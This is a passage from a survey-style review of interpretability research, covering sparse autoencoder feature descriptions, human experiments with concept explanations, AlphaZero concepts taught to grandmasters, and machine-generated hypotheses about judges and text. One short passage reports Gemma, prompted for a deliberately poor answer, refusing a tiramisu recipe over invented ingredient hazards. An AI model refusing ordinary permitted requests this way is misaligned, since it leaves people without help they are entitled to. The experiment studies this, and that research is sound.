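This is a reasonable test of interpretability because it requires predictions, not just a convincing name. But the score depends heavily on the choice of new passages. Suppose the description is "references to coffee", and the new passages are about the weather, tea, a latte and an espresso. If the feature's real activity is 0, 2, 8 and 10, and the model predicts 0, 0, 9 and 9, the correlation is 0.97. Adding a passage about a coffin, for which the model predicts 0 but the real activity is 9, lowers the correlation to 0.65. Coffins are rare in ordinary text, so a random sample of passages would probably miss the problem.

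Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature that stood for a piece of spelling but was described as standing for coffee. They examined public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A feature in a late layer had the automatic description "references to coffee", but it was active on the word fragment "coff" in general, including in "coffin". When they suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

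Another feature supposedly stood for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was just as active on text about exposure in photography. A feature for "Morocco" also responded to other words containing "mor".

Ronge and colleagues don't say how common such mistakes are, and they also found features that fit their descriptions well. A different coffee feature, in a middle layer, was active on coffee in English, German and Japanese, though not on specialist words such as "portafilter". Features for regret and for "would have" also fit theirs. They argue that even a few mistakes this easy to find should worry anyone who wants to rely on the descriptions for safety.

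### Features that stay silent when they should be active

The coffin is an example of a feature that is active where its description implies it shouldn't be. A feature can also stay inactive on text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The method doesn't use the feature's description, so a badly worded one can't affect the result.

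One study tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the text they should have responded to. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. A researcher who used such a feature to find every harmful request in a collection would miss many of them.

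A blind comparison tested whether the new passages were simply bad imitations of a feature's real examples. People compared passages with the real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

Most features did well on this test, but the 6% figure may be an underestimate. Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that need a long context. This removed 79% of the sample in this dictionary and probably left the simpler features. Larger dictionaries also had lower sensitivity on average.

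One known reason features are hard to interpret is that sparsity favors specific features over general ones. If a dictionary has features for both "mathematics" and "algebra", it can use one fewer active entry by leaving "mathematics" off whenever "algebra" is on. The "mathematics" feature then stands for mathematics except algebra, which nobody would guess from its top examples. The theoretical guarantees for sparse autoencoders assume that the shortest description is also the right one, but here the shortest description makes a feature harder to name.

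### Tests without a description

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reuses the idea of the intruding word. The judge gets four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. The intruder activates some other feature, just as the intruding word belonged to some other topic. The researchers also vary how strongly the four passages activate the feature, to test whether it still makes sense when it is only weakly active. But the judge is a language model, so the test measures whether a machine can detect the pattern.

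A more recent technique, the natural language autoencoder, does not use a list of features. One network describes a model's internal state in ordinary sentences, and another tries to reconstruct the state from them. If the reconstruction is good, the sentences must contain the information needed to produce it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a fluent description can pass this test by merely identifying the state, as a licence plate identifies a car, without telling people what the state does in the model.

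### Comparing automated scores with people

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, published in September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues adapted automated scoring to image features and compared it with people. They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had one model caption each square. From the captions and the feature's activity in five images, a language model worked out what the feature responds to. The language model then predicted the activity in each square of ten other images, half of which activated the feature strongly and half of which were chosen at random.

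Twenty-one people did the same task with the images themselves, on a simpler scale of low, medium and high. The task covered only two features, one for tree branches and one for water, because even these took people 25 minutes on average. The researchers used only the answers of the 16 people who had given a specific description of at least one feature.

The researchers left out the six of 20 test images in which the feature was not active. For the remaining 14, the model's score on each image had a correlation of 0.62 with people's average score. This suggests that the same images are difficult for both, but with so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Branches and water are easy to recognise and name, so the study offers no evidence about features that people find obscure, for which an automated score would matter most.

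The language model also predicted the features better than people did. It scored 0.66 for branches, compared with an average of 0.51 for people, and 0.88 for water, compared with 0.63. Most people had correctly identified the branches and the water, but they found it hard to predict how active each feature would be in each square. An automated score may therefore overestimate how well people could predict a feature's activity, even when they have the right name for it.

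Chiaburu and colleagues then compared 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder, image network and dataset. The reconstructions all explained at least 89% of the variance in the representations, but the average automated scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Reconstruction quality, sparsity and the similarity between a feature's most activating images did not predict these scores well. Others had designed the similarity measure to detect features with a single meaning, but on one image network it favoured the original neurons over the sparse autoencoder's features, whereas the automated score favoured the sparse autoencoder's features.

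## Experiments on whether people reason better with learned features

People can know what a feature stands for without reasoning any better. A chess student may recognise every passed pawn on the board and still lose. To find out whether learned features help people reason, researchers have to give them a task and measure the result. They have measured how well people predict a model's answers, how often they catch its mistakes, and how well they solve the problem itself. People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, someone who can predict every answer of a medical program, including the wrong ones, has learned a lot about the program but may have learned nothing about the disease.

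### What people and machines each know

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. Circle H holds people's concepts and the abilities that come with them, and circle M holds the same for a machine. The overlap includes concepts such as king safety in chess, which players have a name for and which McGrath and colleagues could read from AlphaZero's network. Some human concepts and values lie outside M, and the part of M outside H holds what only the machine has. A common candidate for machine-only knowledge is move 37 in the second game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and AlphaGo won the game.

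One position is that explanations should use only concepts that people and machines share. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject this position in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, but they present two arguments for it. The first is that people often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have, so they only need a method for translating machine concepts into ordinary language. The second is that nobody understands what they can't describe. There is also a practical argument that people can check explanations given in familiar terms. If a program flags a mole as possibly malignant because its border is irregular, a doctor can look at the border and disagree. If the reason is a pattern without a name, the doctor can only trust the program or ignore it, and can't explain the decision to the patient.

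The opposite position is that the most valuable part of M is the part people lack. A world champion would learn little from an account of AlphaZero's play in terms of material and king safety, and the account may leave out what makes AlphaZero stronger. In *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kim set the goal of a language that would let people learn from AI. Hewitt and colleagues don't expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close on its own as models improve. People still can't reason about adversarial examples, and a machine that outperforms every expert is likely to have more concepts that experts lack.

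Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that human and machine concepts overlap as much as they seem to. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this name encourages researchers to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment-M", would remind them to look for differences. A familiar name can hide such differences, as with the network dimension for animals that was also high for cages and wire mesh.

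The two positions are closer than they seem, because Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept. They object that the description may be long. Someone who had to describe a house every time, instead of using the word, would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. To that extent the dispute is about convenience. It would be about more than convenience if people could not describe some machine concepts at all, because they would then have to learn those concepts another way, such as from examples.

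### New words for a language model

Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal by adding words to the language model Gemma. They gave each new word its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word. They trained only these embeddings, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain a new word. Each training prompt contained a new word and came with two responses, one to prefer and one to avoid, so the word came to mean whatever distinguished the preferred response from the other.

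Two of the words conveyed human concepts to Gemma. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length limits on the test prompts with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. The other word stood for diversity. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a hidden number. Random guessing would have about a 69% chance after ten guesses (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

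A third word conveyed one of the machine's concepts to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word to distinguish the highest-scoring answer from the lowest. Gemma scored its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for ones that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for ones that were "extremely not" good. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, and when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not good in this sense, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients.

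These experiments measured how the model used the words, not whether people learned anything from them. The third word revealed that Gemma rates effusive answers higher and refusals lower. This is useful to know, but plain English can already express it, so it isn't an example of a concept that needs a new word.

### Searching AlphaZero for concepts that players lack

Chess allows a better test because players can show what they have learned from AlphaZero by finding better moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts missing from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They taught only with examples, so they did not need new words for the concepts.

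For any position, AlphaZero's search plays out many possible continuations and produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it rejects. Let z be the representation of a position in these lines at one layer of the network. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v along which the preferred line (z⁺) scores at least as high as a rejected one (z⁻) at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

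Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Making it small pushes most of those numbers to zero, so the direction depends on only a few of them. (A list of zeros would also meet the condition as written, so in practice the search needs a minimum margin or something similar.) If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

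Suppose each position had only three numbers and the margin were 1. If subtracting the rejected position from the preferred one gives (1, 0, −1), the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1) do equally well. A second comparison, with a difference of (1, −1, 1), rules out (0, 0, −1) and leaves (1, 0, 0) as the best solution. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves.

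This produces many directions, most of them familiar or useless. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways:

1. **Late learning.** They started from positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed in strength by only 75 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess, so the disagreements concerned things AlphaZero had learned late in training.
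2. **Teachability.** For each concept, they collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan followed the direction v. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
3. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild v from the main directions in AlphaZero's representations of its own games, and again from those in its representations of human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1% of what was left.

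Fewer than 2% of candidates would pass both of the last two steps. The researchers also had some evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something that grandmasters' games did not. In one late layer, the representations of 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, about 5% more than the 7,857 spanned by the same number of positions from grandmasters' games.

The novelty check compares only games, so it doesn't show whether a plan is missing from human games because nobody has thought of it or because players know it and consider it too risky. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often applies known ideas in positions where people wouldn't consider them.

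### Teaching the grandmasters

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to solve puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero chose, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts, again without help. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

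| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues reported the fourth grandmaster's second score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16. The journal version lists 7 of 15 but still gives the preprint's gain of 6 percentage points.

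In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of the black king, then retreated it to that square. Several moves later, AlphaZero's line gives up the queen, worth nine points in the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White stands better after the sacrifice, but would be lost if the black pawn were still on its old square. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying it and 2 of 4 afterwards, and described a plan from another puzzle on the same concept as useful but "not natural".

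Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals. The words are familiar, but the description would hardly help anyone find the bishop move. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn the concept, they learned something that even the researchers found hard to put into words. This supports the view that people can acquire concepts from outside the overlap, though a longer description might have worked as well.

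The evidence that the grandmasters learned is suggestive but thin, because there was no control group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues did train some of the machine students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, and those students improved less. Looking at any dozen of AlphaZero's strange moves might prompt a strong player to search for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas and would be harder to influence.

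The puzzles before and after were also different. The researchers assigned them to the two phases at random, which prevents a systematic bias, but with four puzzles per concept one set can easily be harder than the other. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because the smallest value consistent with these counts and this average is about 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

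The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct one, so a grandmaster who found it may have understood the position better or may have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. In chess the two mostly coincide because AlphaZero is so strong, but another move is sometimes just as good, and AlphaZero can be wrong. The study didn't test whether the grandmasters played better games afterward. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and want a larger study. They can't share AlphaZero's code, but they published all the puzzles, so others could repeat the teaching with a control group.

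### Making decisions with named concepts

Concept bottleneck models put the opposite position into practice by forcing a network to reason through the overlap. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced them in 2020. An encoder first estimates a fixed list of concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and a second network predicts the answer from those estimates alone:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a photograph x of a bird, ĉ might contain a number between 0 and 1 for "yellow wings" and another for "hooked beak", and ŷ would be the species. People can read and change these numbers. If the model has missed the hooked beak, a user can change its number from 0 to 1, and the second network then recomputes ŷ.

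Koh and colleagues found that such corrections made the models more accurate, but the corrections were made by a program that used the true labels. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues let people make the corrections, in one study of blackjack and another of skin diagnosis.

The 104 blackjack players, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games, the first without a model. In the other games, a model estimated concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card from pictures of the cards, then recommended a move. If it misread a total of 17 as 7, for example, it would recommend taking another card, and a player who corrected the total would get better advice. The researchers assigned people to one of two models, which chose the right move for about 99% and 81% of test pictures.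 They also varied what people saw: only the recommendation, the recommendation and the concepts, or both with sliders for editing the concepts. Another group had the sliders and heatmaps showing which parts of the picture the model used to estimate each concept. The table gives the share of moves that agreed with a published strategy guide.

| What people saw | 99% model | 81% model |
|---|---|---|
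| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Recommendation and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| With sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| With sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| With sliders and heatmaps, sliders not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| With sliders and heatmaps, sliders used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

In the first game, without a model, people chose the right move 74.4% of the time. They played better when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042), but this was a one-tailed test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. People who used the sliders did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

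The concepts may also have helped simply by doing some of the player's arithmetic, since one of them was the sum of the player's cards. A calculator might have helped too, without explaining anything about the model. People with the better model would have done even better by following all its recommendations, because it was right more often than any group. Unlike the grandmasters, participants didn't have to play on their own afterwards, so the study didn't test whether they had improved.

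In the skin study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each classified 10 photographs as either melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model estimated 22 concepts that dermatologists use, such as "plaque" and "scale". The model alone classified 70% of the photographs correctly, and the doctors classified 78.3% correctly with its help. Every doctor saw the concepts and none worked without the model, so the results don't show whether the concepts helped. Doctors who edited the concepts were right 78.6% of the time, about the same as the 78.0% for those who didn't.

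Editing did little partly because it seldom changed the model's answer. Only 14 of 93 edits changed it in the skin study, and 29 of 243 in the blackjack study. People's edits usually made the concept list more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's final answers, except with the weaker blackjack model. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weight the concepts differently than people would. Even a correctly named concept can therefore affect the decision in ways people don't expect.

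They also mention an earlier system that recommended documents, in which users' edits improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%. One likely reason for the difference is that people know their own interests better than any model does. In blackjack, the better model's estimates of the concepts were right 99.8% of the time, which left people with almost nothing to correct.

### Catching a model's mistakes

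In the blackjack study, adding concepts to a model's recommendation mostly just made people follow more advice. Agreement rose from 79.8% to 84.5% with the better model and from 70.4% to 73.9% with the weaker one. If the concepts had helped people spot mistakes, they should have followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. The two increases are too similar to suggest that people used the concepts to tell good advice from bad.

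The results for doctors are more hopeful. When they edited concepts, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, close to its actual accuracy of 70%. When they didn't, they agreed 81.8% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this to mean that editing helped the doctors trust the model only as much as its accuracy justified. But the doctors chose when to edit, and may have done so mainly when they already suspected a mistake. In that case, editing didn't cause the lower agreement.

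In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested directly whether people object when an AI uses a flawed concept. They showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks. A simulated AI had labelled each scene as dangerous or not, and its explanation consisted of five other photographs that it supposedly treated as similar. People could infer what the AI relied on from what the five had in common. If the trespasser was close to the tracks in all of them, the AI was using distance, which is sensible. If all five had the same background as the original, it was using the background and might fail at another location.

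Each person rated 128 such explanations by how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100:

| Property of the scene | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rated the AI higher for keeping to the relevant properties, but they didn't rate it lower for keeping to the background. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated constant and varied backgrounds about equally, 14 preferred a constant background, and five preferred a varied one. When distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. They gave these ratings even though they had been told in an instruction video that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI can recognise other scenes.

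A rating is an indirect measure, since some people may have noticed the repeated background and thought it harmless. All the photographs came from one railway testing facility, so the backgrounds differed only superficially. Müller and Klausing also cite earlier experiments in which explanations of this kind did help people find flaws, but those flaws were separate objects in a small part of the image, such as a watermark on an X-ray. People may be able to spot a bad concept when an explanation isolates it, but not when they must infer it from what several busy scenes share.

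Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might help here because they present features one at a time. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) introduces SAEfarer, a tool for finding features associated with a text classifier's mistakes. The example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. For each of the SAE's 6,144 features, the tool collects the articles that activate it and counts how the model classified them. Users can then find, for instance, the features with the highest share of technology articles that the model mistook for business. They can also read the passages that activate a feature and test whether their own text activates it.

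Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each tried the tool for 30 minutes and then gave interviews. They found the rankings helpful, but the tool showed only short snippets, so when a feature had a high error rate, they couldn't always tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Some features made no sense to them, and others did not respond as expected to the text they typed in. One student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to learn how to improve the tool, so they had no comparison group and didn't count the mistakes participants found or explained. The study therefore did not test whether SAE features help people catch a classifier's errors.

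### Predicting a model from its explanations

An explanation can also fail by misdescribing the model, as when a feature that is active on "coffin" is labeled "coffee". Developers usually assume that a more correct explanation gives people a better understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

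The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw a series of wiggly curves that the researchers had generated and an AI had supposedly sorted into class A and class B. Every curve had one stretch, 15% of its length, with an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. Random ups and downs of similar size made this stretch hard to find. A coloured band over the curve marked the part the AI had used. The band alone didn't reveal the class, so people had to look at the curve under it.

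The researchers chose curves because in earlier experiments with photographs, people could often recognise the object themselves, whatever the explanation highlighted. The band overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

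| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Explanations helped more when they were more correct, but the benefit did not increase evenly. The groups with 70% and 55% overlap did clearly worse than the group with 100%, and hardly differed from each other. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 15 percentage points to a small gain. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold below which an explanation is almost useless, but four levels are too few to locate it.

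The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully correct explanations, some people predicted nearly everything and others did little better than guess. Fewer people succeeded as the explanations got worse, and at 70% and 55% correctness nobody got more than three-quarters right. Even for a rule as simple as peak or valley, a perfectly correct explanation was not enough for many people. The band showed them where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for. A verbal explanation such as "the AI looks for a peak here" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one. It also used a simulated classifier with artificial explanations, so it can't show how often features from real networks fall below the threshold.

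Some people predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. They may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, much as the grandmasters could find some of AlphaZero's moves without a name for the concept. People's ratings of the explanations didn't reliably indicate how well they could predict the AI either, because the two were related only in the group whose explanations were fully correct.

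## Cases in which learned features led researchers to new ideas

The people in those experiments worked on problems whose answers the experimenters already knew. Researchers looking for a new idea have no known answer to check against. They have to turn a learned feature into a statement, then find out whether the statement is true and whether it is new.

An early case comes from knot theory. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues trained a network to use a list of a knot's geometric measurements to predict its signature, a whole number from topology. The network predicted well, although mathematicians had not known of a strong link between the signature and these measurements. The researchers found that three of the measurements affected the predictions most. The mathematicians on the team combined these three into a single quantity, the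 "natural slope", and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature, with an error limited by the knot's volume. They found counterexamples to this first version and proved a corrected one.

In this case a proof could settle whether the idea was true, and the network's inputs already had names. Researchers in other fields usually have neither advantage.

### Judges and defendants' faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, started from the pixels of mug shots, which are meaningless individually. They studied hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk of flight or rearrest.

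A network that saw only the mug shots could partly predict the judges' decisions. The quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jail rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. But the face explained only about 3% of the variation in the judges' decisions, and all the researchers' data together explained 11%.

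The researchers then had other people put the network's knowledge into words:

1. They trained a second network to generate realistic mug shots from a list of numbers.
2. They moved a generated face through this representation in the direction that most changed its predicted chance of detention. This gave pairs of similar faces with very different predictions, such as 13% and 41%.
3. They showed 50 pairs each to 54 people, who guessed which defendant the judge would jail, saw the right answer, and at the end described the differences they had noticed.
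4. They asked 343 other people to rate 32,881 real mug shots for the feature that the first group had named most often.

With pairs of real mug shots, people guessed correctly 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. With the generated pairs, they reached 67% after 30 examples, and nearly 40% of them named how well-groomed the defendant looked. The researchers then trained a new predictor on detained and released defendants who matched on grooming, and repeated the procedure. About 22% of the comments referred to how heavy or full the face was. Agreement was much higher in a trial run with faces that differed in age, where 81.5% of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

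Judges released defendants more often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. An increase of one standard deviation in grooming was associated with a detention rate 2.0 percentage points lower, and the same increase in heaviness with a rate 2.8 points lower. The average detention rate was 23.3%. After controlling for demographics, facial traits known from psychology and people's guesses about the judges, the difference for heaviness was still about 2.6 points, but the difference for grooming fell to about 1.0 and was only borderline significant. The hypothesis about heaviness therefore has better support than the one about grooming.

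To find out whether practitioners already knew this, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base these decisions on. Apart from race, nobody mentioned the defendant's appearance. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about individual defendants were roughly as accurate as the network's, but the two sets of predictions had little in common, so the staff and the network had evidently picked up different things.

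Most of what the network had learned is still unnamed. Known features and people's guesses explained 22% of the variation in its predictions, and adding the two new features raised this to 27%. Repeating the procedure might identify more features, but some of the rest may be patterns that the face generator cannot produce or that people cannot describe.

Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open whether grooming and heaviness cause judges to decide differently. In an experiment, they randomly varied both features in generated faces and asked people to decide as if they were judges. People were more likely to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants, even when the criminal records were equally serious. But the participants weren't judges, and the researchers say that only a field experiment could settle the question. *The Measurement Revolution?*, a 2026 paper on measurement with AI,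 makes the same point about this kind of work in general, calling a generated hypothesis "only the beginning".

### Who had the idea

Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately had outsiders name the features. If the two economists had looked at the faces themselves and come up with "well-groomed", nobody could have told whether the idea came from the network or from their own experience. They call this the Rorschach test problem, after the inkblots in which people see whatever they bring to them. When many people independently see the same feature, it is more likely to be in the faces.

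Other researchers have looked for the patterns themselves. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a study of how people play simple games, in which an algorithm predicted the players' choices better than the leading economic models did. The researchers then studied the games where the algorithm was right and the economic models were wrong. This approach can produce good ideas, but it depends more on the individual researcher.

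Using outsiders limits the procedure, because people can only name what they already have a concept for. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore say that it cannot produce entirely new concepts, as gravity and probability once were. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's moves may have been less limited in this way, because they learned from examples and didn't need a name for what they learned.

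Sometimes nobody can say what a network has learned. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues in which a network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays must therefore show some source of pain that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the researchers could not isolate it.

### Hypotheses from sparse autoencoder features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that automates the whole process of generating hypotheses from text. It starts with texts that have a known outcome, such as headlines and how often people clicked on them. It trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the texts' representations and uses a regression to select the features that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares texts that activate each selected feature with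 texts that don't, and its description of the feature is the hypothesis. One such hypothesis is that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised or shocked.

The outcome might depend on the feature but not on its description, as with the feature for "coff" that had the label "coffee". Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active, Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description, and Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The predictive strength of the feature is the difference it makes to the average outcome:

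S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the description. Let r be the smaller of two shares: how many of the texts that activate the feature fit the description, and how many of the texts that fit the description activate the feature. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − r) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

Suppose a feature is active on 10% of headlines and makes a difference of 0.16. If both shares are 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the description makes a difference of at least 0.05. If both are 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.22, which is more than 0.16, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore helps only when descriptions are very accurate, and the test on new texts matters more.

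For that test, a language model marked which held-out texts fitted each description, and Movva and colleagues checked whether the marks predicted the outcome. They compared their method with three others, each of which proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. The table gives the number that were statistically significant after a correction for testing 20 at once:

| Source of the hypotheses | Headlines and clicks | Restaurant reviews and ratings | Speeches in Congress and party | Total of 60 |
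|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Neurons of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| A topic model | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| A language model that reads labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

For cost reasons, the second and fourth methods used at most 20,000 texts, while the SAE method had 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. This difference can't explain the SAE method's lead on headlines, because that collection was small enough for every method to use all of it. On reviews, the fourth method's hypotheses predicted ratings slightly better overall, but partly by restating the question, as in the hypothesis that reviewers who are disappointed with the meal give low ratings.

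Some of the findings were also new. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the same speeches. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 remained significant after they accounted for the phrases. The earlier list included "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase but did not show what the speakers thought of them. One new hypothesis was that Democrats criticise oil companies, which is more informative but would surprise few observers of American politics.

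A hypothesis can also predict an outcome for the wrong reason. The website with the headlines had shown visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article, so differences in clicks were due to the headlines. But nobody had randomised whether a headline mentioned surprise, and those that did may have differed in other ways. Similarly, a feature for farming might predict a speaker's party only because the parties win in different states. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can account for such background variables. Experts rated the hypotheses this added as more useful than those it replaced.

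Testing many features raises the risk of chance findings. With 10,000 features and the usual 5% threshold, about 500 would look significant even if none were related to the outcome. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) tests all the features at once and limits the probability of k or more false discoveries, for a k the researcher chooses in advance. Features are described only after they pass. Carlson objects to methods that let researchers choose which hypotheses to test, including the one used for the mug shots, because researchers could cherry-pick.

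Carlson also thinks researchers would find it hard to get the result they want by trying one SAE after another, because similar features tend to recur. The experiments with different random seeds are less reassuring, since many features did not reappear in a second run.

### Proteins and butterflies

Biology seems a promising field for such methods because its models learn from data people can't read fluently. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a protein language model, which learns from amino acid sequences much as other models learn from text. Many features were active at sites biologists had already named. When one of these features was active on a protein whose database entry didn't mention a site of that kind, it suggested that the entry might be incomplete. Completing such entries adds facts about individual proteins, but in terms biologists already use.

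Adams and colleagues found features in a protein model that predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat (described in Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Each feature suggests a hypothesis about how a protein's structure produces the property it predicts. To confirm such a hypothesis, researchers would have to change the structure and measure the effect.

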